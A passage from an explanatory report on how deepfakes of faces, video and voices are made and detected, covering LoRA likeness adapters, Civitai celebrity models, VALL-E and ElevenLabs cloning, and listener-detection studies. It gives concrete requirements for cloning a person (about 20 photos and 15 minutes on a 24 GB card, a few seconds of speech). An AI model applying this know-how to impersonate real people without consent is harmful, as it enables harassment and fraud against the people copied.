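*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of values LoRA trains in one layer as r × (inputs + outputs), where r is the rank, the narrow dimension that B and A share. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16,777,216 weights. At a rank of 8, LoRA trains 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 values, 256 times fewer. Training fewer values saves memory because training software stores running averages for each one it adjusts. The adapter is also a small separate file, so people can share a likeness without sharing the whole model.

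Other models need no fine-tuning because they take a photo as input alongside the text, much as SimSwap takes an identity embedding. FastComposer does this with an image encoder. *DreamTuner* (2023) describes a model that also works from a single image, but reports that a few steps of fine-tuning still improved the likeness.

### Thousands of ready-made likenesses

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how many such models people had made public. They first collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, up to December 2024. They found 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four fifths also carried the LoRA tag. The "Celebrity" tag was often applied to people who were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

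Uploaders add the tag, so the team also checked a second set by hand. It held 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open model, from Civitai and the larger repository Hugging Face. About 2,080 targeted identifiable people, including 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants. Of the people targeted, 96% were women. Names, tags and descriptions suggested that many of the models were for sexual images. The team found no mention of the subjects' consent on any model page they examined.

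These counts leave out models that people kept private, and downloads do not show what people made. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons, so they relied on uploaders' descriptions and online tutorials to report that a likeness can require as few as 20 images, 24 GB of graphics memory and 15 minutes. Some of the most popular models used around 200 images. Their description of the hardware as a "consumer-grade laptop" is optimistic, since 24 GB is the memory of a high-end desktop card such as the RTX 4090.

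### Fakes of familiar faces

People are very good at recognising familiar faces, so a fake of a celebrity should be harder to pass off than a fake of an invented person. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, tested this with 100 celebrities. They gave ChatGPT a real photo of each celebrity and asked for a new picture of the same person in a different pose. By their account, ChatGPT used DALL·E, a diffusion model, to make the pictures. They did not need to fine-tune the model.

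In the main experiment, 115 participants each judged 50 real and 50 generated pictures with the celebrity's name on screen. They were right 52% of the time, no better than guessing. According to the team's statistical model, participants recognised 70% of the real photos but only 32% of the fakes. Knowing the face well helped them accept real photos but, if anything, made them slightly worse at catching fakes.

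A second group of 127 people saw each picture between two photos labelled as real. Their accuracy rose to 58%, mostly because they caught more fakes. That is still poor, given that they had real photos for comparison.

The conditions favoured the fakes somewhat. Kramer and colleagues adjusted the colour, contrast and blur of the generated pictures to match the real ones, and cropped everything to the head and neck. The cropping removed hands and backgrounds, where errors might have shown. The adjustments also made the test a fairer measure of the faces themselves, because participants could otherwise have picked out the fakes by their unusually clean image quality.

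### From pictures to video

Sora, the video model OpenAI announced in February 2024, generates the frames of a video together. A model that generated each frame separately would start from different noise each time, so a collar or an earring could change between frames. An encoder compresses the clip in space and time, and the software cuts the result into space-time patches, small blocks that each cover part of the picture over a few frames.

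A diffusion transformer then removes the noise from all the patches at once. A transformer is a network built around attention, and here each patch attends to the others, much as picture positions attend to words in cross-attention. A patch showing an earring in the fourth second can draw on the patches that showed it in the first, even if the head turned away in between. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI credits larger-scale pretraining with the first signs of object permanence, meaning things continue to exist when out of view.

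This consistency takes a lot of computation. Suppose a five-second clip becomes 100,000 patches. If each patch attends to every other, a single layer makes 10 billion comparisons, and a clip twice as long needs four times as many. The model repeats the whole calculation at every denoising step.

OpenAI released Sora 2, with synchronised speech and sound effects, in September 2025 and withdrew the product on 26 April 2026, partly because of computing costs. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, reports that it used too much computing power. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* lists it among the "side projects" that OpenAI cut because they tied up servers, and reports a plan to bring it back.

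Other companies have since moved ahead, though no single model leads every ranking. On SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark for turning a still image into video, MiniMax H3 came first in October 2026 with 71.46 points, according to 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026). Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash scored 67.38, Alibaba's Wan 3.0 66.63 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 64.63. Seedance and Gemini scored zero on some tasks because of limits on real people, clip length or content, so the order partly reflects what each company allows, and a model with weaker safeguards can gain points. On Arena, where people vote without knowing which model made a clip, two versions of Seedance ranked sixth and seventh in mid-November, just ahead of Wan 3.0, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

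Safeguards on a company's servers do not apply to someone who runs a model at home, so the quality of open models matters more for deepfakes than which model ranks first overall. *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that at least one model with downloadable weights ranked in the top three for quality in another blind vote in November. Closed models had dominated a year earlier. Clips of 15 to 30 seconds with built-in sound are now standard.

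### A talking portrait from one photo

Wav2Lip alters the mouth in existing footage, so the head movements, blinks and glances are real. Microsoft's VASA-1 (2024) starts from a single photo and a recording of speech, so it has to generate those movements too.

The system animates a photo of a person to match speech by separating appearance from motion. An encoder extracts the person's appearance from the photo. A diffusion transformer, guided by the speech, then turns noise into a sequence of motion codes that describe the lips, expression and head movement together. A decoder combines each code with the appearance to draw a frame. The system can run in real time because the diffusion model generates only the motion codes, not the pixels. It also accepts instructions about gaze and emotion, according to *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, an overview of such systems by Hasan, Saha and colleagues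 (2026).

Lip-sync therefore needs a suitable video of the target, while a portrait model can animate someone who appears only in photos. But the portrait model's movements are merely plausible for the speech, so a viewer who knows the person might notice a head tilt that the person never makes.

### What viewers and detectors still catch

Hasan and colleagues tested how well 271 people could spot fake videos of faces. Each participant rated 20 silent five-second clips on a scale from "Definitely computer generated" to "Definitely taken by camera". The team averaged the ratings for each clip, so the results reflect group judgment, which is usually more accurate than one person's. They also ran ten automatic detectors on the same clips. The detector score below is the average chance that a detector scores a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real clip, so guessing would give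 50%.

| Generator | Type | Fakes caught by viewers | Average detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AniFaceDiff (2024) | diffusion | 96% | 49% |
| HyperReenact (2023) | GAN | 95% | 73% |
| FaceFusion (2022) | GAN | 75% | 70% |
| TPSMM (2022) | image warping | 68% | 66% |
| FaceVid (2021) | GAN | 59% | 67% |
| FADM (2023) | diffusion | 55% | 76% |
| Four recent systems, including VASA-1 | mostly diffusion | 48% | 58% |

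Viewers caught 71% of the fakes on average and rarely mistook a real clip for a fake, but they missed just over half of the clips from the four recent systems. Hasan and colleagues argue that diffusion fakes are inherently harder to detect than GAN fakes, but their results are mixed. Viewers caught nearly all the clips from AniFaceDiff, a diffusion model, and had much more trouble with FaceVid, a GAN from 2021. The detectors, however, did no better than guessing on the AniFaceDiff clips.

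The clips had no sound, so viewers could not check whether the lips matched the words. Viewers did considerably better with sharper video, which suggests that compression on social media hides some signs of fakery. All the generators date from 2024 or earlier, so the results probably understate how convincing the video models of late 2026 are.

### Target data, hardware and time

The developer does the pretraining, with no particular target in mind. For Stable Diffusion's first version, this took 150,000 GPU-hours and a vast collection of captioned pictures from the web. Anyone can then run the finished model on a graphics card with about 10 GB of memory, or less at reduced numerical precision.

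Copying a person's face takes one to a few dozen photos. DreamBooth uses three to five, and makers of LoRA adapters typically report using 20 or more. The shortest training times they report are about 15 minutes on a 24 GB graphics card. Users don't have to train models that accept a photo as input. ChatGPT produced the celebrity pictures in Kramer's study from one photo each, and its users don't need a graphics card because it runs on OpenAI's servers.

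Video needs much more computing power than a still picture but no more data about the target, since VASA-1 also works from one photo. The leading services run on their owners' servers, but specialised video models such as StreamingSwap can run on a single consumer graphics card.

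## How a voice is cloned from a few seconds of speech

A text-to-speech cloner takes text and a sample of the target's speech, and produces audio of the target's voice saying those words. Voice conversion starts from another person's speech, recorded or live, instead of text. *When voices can be cloned*, a study of singers, defines it as changing the speaker's timbre, the quality that makes two voices sound different on the same note, while keeping the words.

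Voice conversion is the audio counterpart of a face swap. The model changes a performer's voice to the target's but keeps the performer's pauses, stress and emotion. In a common design, an encoder keeps the speech sounds and discards most of the speaker's identity, and a decoder rebuilds the sound in the target's voice. The result depends on the performer, because timbre is only part of how a person sounds. A converted song can have the target singer's timbre without their vibrato or phrasing. A text-to-speech cloner has no performance to copy, so it has to generate the timing and melody of each sentence.

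### From hours of speech to a speaker embedding

Older text-to-speech systems learned one voice from dozens of hours of studio recordings, or many voices from tens of minutes each. Jia, Zhang and colleagues at Google reduced the audio needed for a voice to about five seconds in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (2018). Their system consists of three separately trained networks.

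The speaker encoder learned to tell whether two clips came from the same person. Its training set had 36 million clips from 18,000 people, with background noise and no transcripts. The encoder turns a clip into a speaker embedding, a list of 256 numbers that represents a voice in the way the identity embedding represents a face.

The synthesiser turns text into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. The chart has 80 bands and a new column every 12.5 milliseconds, so a second of speech takes 80 columns, or 6,400 values. The synthesiser receives the speaker embedding along with the text at every step, so the same sentence produces a different chart for each speaker. A third network, the vocoder, turns the chart into a sound wave.

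Jia and colleagues tested the system on 11 people whose voices were not in the synthesiser's training data. Listeners gave the clones 4.20 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.49 for real recordings. Similarity was lower, at 3.28 when a clone was paired with a real clip of the same person. Two real clips of one person scored 4.67, and clips of two different people of the same sex scored 2.25. The clones had the right pitch range but lost some of each person's characteristic rhythm. They sometimes had the wrong accent because the encoder's training data was all North American and most of the test speakers were British.

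Likeness improved when the encoder was trained on more speakers. On audiobook recordings, the similarity score rose from 2.23 with 1,200 speakers to 2.54 with 8,400 and 3.03 with 18,000. The largest training set also came from a different source, so the number of speakers may not explain the whole gain.

The synthesiser could also generate natural-sounding voices that belonged to nobody when Jia and colleagues gave it random embeddings, much as StyleGAN generates faces. An embedding of 256 numbers can hold only limited detail about a real person's voice, so a longer recording adds little. The team concluded that a closer likeness would require fine-tuning.

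### How VALL-E continues a recording

Microsoft's VALL-E, described in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), takes the voice sample itself as input instead of a separate speaker embedding. It was trained to continue the recording, much as a language model continues a text.

A language model works with tokens, items from a fixed list, so VALL-E first turns sound into tokens. It uses EnCodec, a neural audio codec (an encoder and decoder for compressing sound). The encoder reduces each second of sound from 24,000 measurements to 75 frames. EnCodec then represents each frame with eight tokens, one from each of eight codebooks, each a list of 1,024 standard patterns.

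Each codebook corrects the error left by the ones before it. Suppose a frame were the single number 0.738. If the closest entry in the first codebook is 0.7, the remaining error is 0.038. If the second codebook's closest entry to that error is 0.04, the error shrinks to −0.002. Real entries are long lists of numbers, but they work the same way. The first codebook therefore captures the broad sound, including much of the speaker's identity, and later ones add finer detail.

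At 75 time steps a second and 8 tokens per step, a three-second sample becomes 1,800 tokens. Each token identifies one of 1,024 entries, which takes 10 bits, so speech takes 6,000 bits a second, compared with 384,000 for the uncompressed sound.

VALL-E then generates new speech in four steps:

1. The software converts the sample's transcript and the new sentence into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech.
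2. A transformer receives all the phonemes, followed by the sample's 225 tokens from the first codebook. It predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats until it predicts an end marker.
3. Another transformer fills in the other seven codebooks, one at a time but for all frames at once. It can use all 1,800 tokens of the sample.
4. The codec's decoder turns the finished tokens into sound.

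Training the first transformer means making the correct next token as probable as possible:

loss = −sum of log P(token t | phonemes, all tokens before t)

The model must generate the first codebook's tokens in order because the length of the speech isn't known in advance. A slow speaker needs more frames than a fast one, and generating them in order lets the model match the sample's pace. Once the first codebook is complete, the length is fixed, and the model can generate each of the other seven codebooks in a single step, with all its tokens in parallel. Ten seconds of speech therefore takes 757 steps, 750 of them for the first codebook, instead of the 6,000 needed to generate every token in turn.

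No one had to label the voices for training. Each clip came from a single recording, so its opening served as a voice sample, and the model predicted the rest better if it kept to the same voice. When Wang and colleagues withheld this sample from the first transformer, the speaker-similarity score fell from 0.585 to 0.236.

The training data was 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people, at least 100 times as much as earlier systems used. Speech-recognition software wrote the transcripts. The team tested VALL-E on 40 new speakers, with three seconds of speech from each:

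| Audiobook speech | Word errors | Similarity (automatic) | Similarity (listeners, out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YourTTS, the best earlier system | 7.7% | 0.337 | 3.45 |
| VALL-E | 5.9% | 0.580 | 4.38 |
| Real speech | 2.2% | 0.754 | 4.50 |

A speaker-verification network produces the automatic similarity score, and word errors are counted from speech-recognition transcripts of each clip. Only six listeners rated similarity.

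These results support the three-second claim for people reading audiobooks in English. On VCTK, a collection with more varied accents, listeners rated VALL-E 3.81 for similarity and real speech 4.29. Longer samples raised the automatic similarity score there from 0.382 at three seconds to 0.484 at ten.

### Skipped words and endless silence

VALL-E sometimes slurred, skipped or repeated words, because nothing in its design forces it to pronounce each phoneme exactly once. It also chose each first-codebook token at random according to the predicted probabilities, so an unlikely choice could spoil a sentence. Restricting the choice to the most probable tokens, called nucleus sampling, is steadier, but the model can get stuck in a loop. For example, it may keep extending a pause because the most probable continuation of silence is more silence.

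*VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combined the two methods. The model picks a token by nucleus sampling, then picks again from the full range if that token has appeared too often recently. It can also predict tokens in groups, and predicting two at a time halves the number of steps. With one attempt per sentence, its word error rate was 1.5%, compared with 3.1% for a retrained VALL-E and 1.6% for real speech.

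The software made fewer word errors with the clone than with a human reader, so the clone was easier for it to transcribe, and people may also find clones easier to understand. According to the Acoustical Society of America's *AI voices are easier to understand than human voices* (2026), researchers in London found that voice clones were easier to understand in noise than the people they imitated.

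Chen and colleagues say VALL-E 2 reaches "human parity" on two speech collections. Listeners rated its clones as more similar to the sample (4.61) than another real recording of the same person (4.13). This is probably due more to the test than to the voices, because audiobook narrators change their tone from passage to passage, while a clone copies the tone of its sample. The verification network instead scored real speech higher (0.779) than the clones (0.643).

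### What a few seconds can and cannot contain

A few seconds of audio can be enough because the model has already learned the general patterns of speech, and how voices vary, from thousands of people during pretraining. The sample only has to show which voice to use. Someone with a deep, resonant "ah" is likely to have a deep, resonant "oh" as well, so the model can estimate sounds that never occur in the sample.

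A short sample contains little information about habits such as where a person pauses, which words they stress or how they sound when angry. The model fills these gaps with whatever is typical of similar voices in its training data, so the clone may convince a stranger but not a relative. Clones of people with unusual accents are the least accurate, because the training data contains fewer similar speakers.

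VALL-E also copies temporary features of the sample. Wang and colleagues found that when the speaker in the sample sounded angry or the recording had an echo, the generated speech did too. The clone therefore matches that recording more closely, but it may not match how the person sounds on another day.

### Flow matching

Other systems generate the whole clip together instead of one token after another. Many use flow matching. As in diffusion, training mixes real examples with noise, but the network learns the direction from the noise to the speech:

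mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × speech

direction = speech − noise

Suppose one value is −1 in the noise and 0.5 in the speech. The direction is 1.5, and halfway along, at t = 0.5, the mixture is −0.25. Following the direction for the remaining half gives −0.25 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.5, the value in the speech. In practice, the network's estimate of the direction changes from step to step, so generation takes several steps.

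Generating all the speech at once avoids the loops of token-by-token generation, but the system has to set the length of the speech beforehand, which Chen and colleagues argue makes the delivery less natural. They also note that earlier systems of this kind, such as Meta's Voicebox, needed training data that marked when each sound occurred. F5-TTS, a 2024 model with downloadable weights, doesn't need those timings. It pads the text with filler tokens until it is as long as the speech, and the network learns where each sound goes.

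### Commercial cloning and consent

ElevenLabs, a well-known voice-cloning company, sells both zero-shot cloning and fine-tuning. According to its *Voice cloning*, the instant, zero-shot service uses the recording as a reference while generating speech, and less than two minutes of audio can be enough. The company warns that a clone made from calm narration may sound different when expressing strong emotion. Its professional service requires a more expensive plan and fine-tunes the model on about 30 minutes of high-quality speech. Fine-tuning takes minutes, and ElevenLabs says it better captures a person's style and emotional range.

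The advertised minimum length of audio needed to clone a voice keeps falling. ElevenLabs advertises *AI voice cloning from a few seconds of audio*. Rakt (2026), in *Cette nouvelle IA n'a besoin que de 10 secondes*, and Webrazzi's *ElevenLabs, 90'dan fazla dili destekleyen Eleven v4 ve v4 Turbo'yu tanıttı* (2026) both give ten seconds for the company's Eleven v4 model, released in September 2026. Google's Gemini 3.8 TTS, from the same month, requires 30 seconds and a consent check, according to Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*. These figures are the least audio each service accepts and don't measure how closely the clone resembles the speaker.

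In *Eleven v4*, the company's launch announcement, Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) report that listeners preferred the model to competitors in about 75% of blind comparisons. That test measured speech quality, not resemblance to a particular person. They also say that a cloned voice can speak more than 90 languages with a native accent, so a fake can be in a language the target doesn't speak.

In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), a magician made the recording for $150 with ElevenLabs, which offered instant cloning from $5 a month.

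In March 2025, the nonprofit Consumer Reports reviewed six voice-cloning companies and found that four, including ElevenLabs, had no technical safeguard to ensure that the speaker had agreed to be cloned. ElevenLabs now says that both of its services have a voice check, which is meant to confirm that the person requesting the clone is the person in the recording. The company admits that the check cannot guarantee this, and its terms make the user responsible for having permission.

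### Whether listeners can tell

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs' instant service, using two recordings of each person. Two clips of the study's average length would total about 11 seconds. In one test, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the speaker was the same in both, without being told that some voices were artificial. The typical participant accepted a clone as the real speaker 83% of the time, but mistook two similar-sounding real people for the same person only 11% of the time. This is good evidence that a clone made from a short sample can convince people who don't know the speaker.

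Another 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or generated. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues ran a similar test in Britain (*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, 2025), using 40 real voices and a clone of each made from about four minutes of speech. Fifty people took part, and another fifty did a version that also included 40 invented AI voices.

| Test | Real voices judged human | Clones judged human |
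|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 67% | 39% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 62% | 58% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with invented voices | 72% | 70% |

Both studies found that clones often pass as human, but at different rates. Barrington's listeners were right 64% of the time overall, and Lavan's about 52%, barely better than guessing. Listeners judged only 39% of the invented voices human, a much lower share than for the clones.

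The choice of clips may explain much of the difference. Lavan and colleagues used single read sentences and removed breaths and background noise from both real and cloned speech. Barrington's clips included spontaneous answers, which gave listeners more to judge by. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the team could not separate the effect of length from that of scripting. The team suggests asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions.

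Practice may not make people much better at recognizing AI voices. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not make them better at identifying the voices. Training helped more with GAN faces, perhaps because their flaws were easier to point out.

Neither Barrington's nor Lavan's study used voices that the listeners knew, although a scam call may imitate a relative. The University of York's *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research* (2026) describes a planned test with a famous voice. Participants will compare real recordings of the actor with a replica that ElevenLabs made under licence. The August announcement gives no results, so it doesn't show whether familiarity helps listeners tell the two apart.

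### Target data, hardware and time

Three to ten seconds of clear speech can produce a clone that strangers often accept as real, at least for English and common accents. About 30 minutes of speech is enough to fine-tune a model, which should capture more of the person's speaking habits, though the evidence comes mainly from the company that sells fine-tuning. Voice conversion also needs a performer, whose delivery can supply some of what a short sample lacks.

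Pretraining takes far more speech than any one person could provide, but its hardware needs are modest compared with those of image models. Microsoft trained VALL-E on 16 V100 processors, far fewer than Stable Diffusion needed. People using a commercial service need only a browser. Open models can run on a user's own graphics card, and one of them, F5-TTS, takes about 0.15 seconds to generate each second of speech, according to its developers.

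An instant clone is ready as soon as the user uploads the sample, and it can produce speech quickly enough for a conversation. Staniszewski and Dabkowski say that Eleven v4 Turbo, the faster version of their model, typically takes 0.15 seconds to start producing speech.
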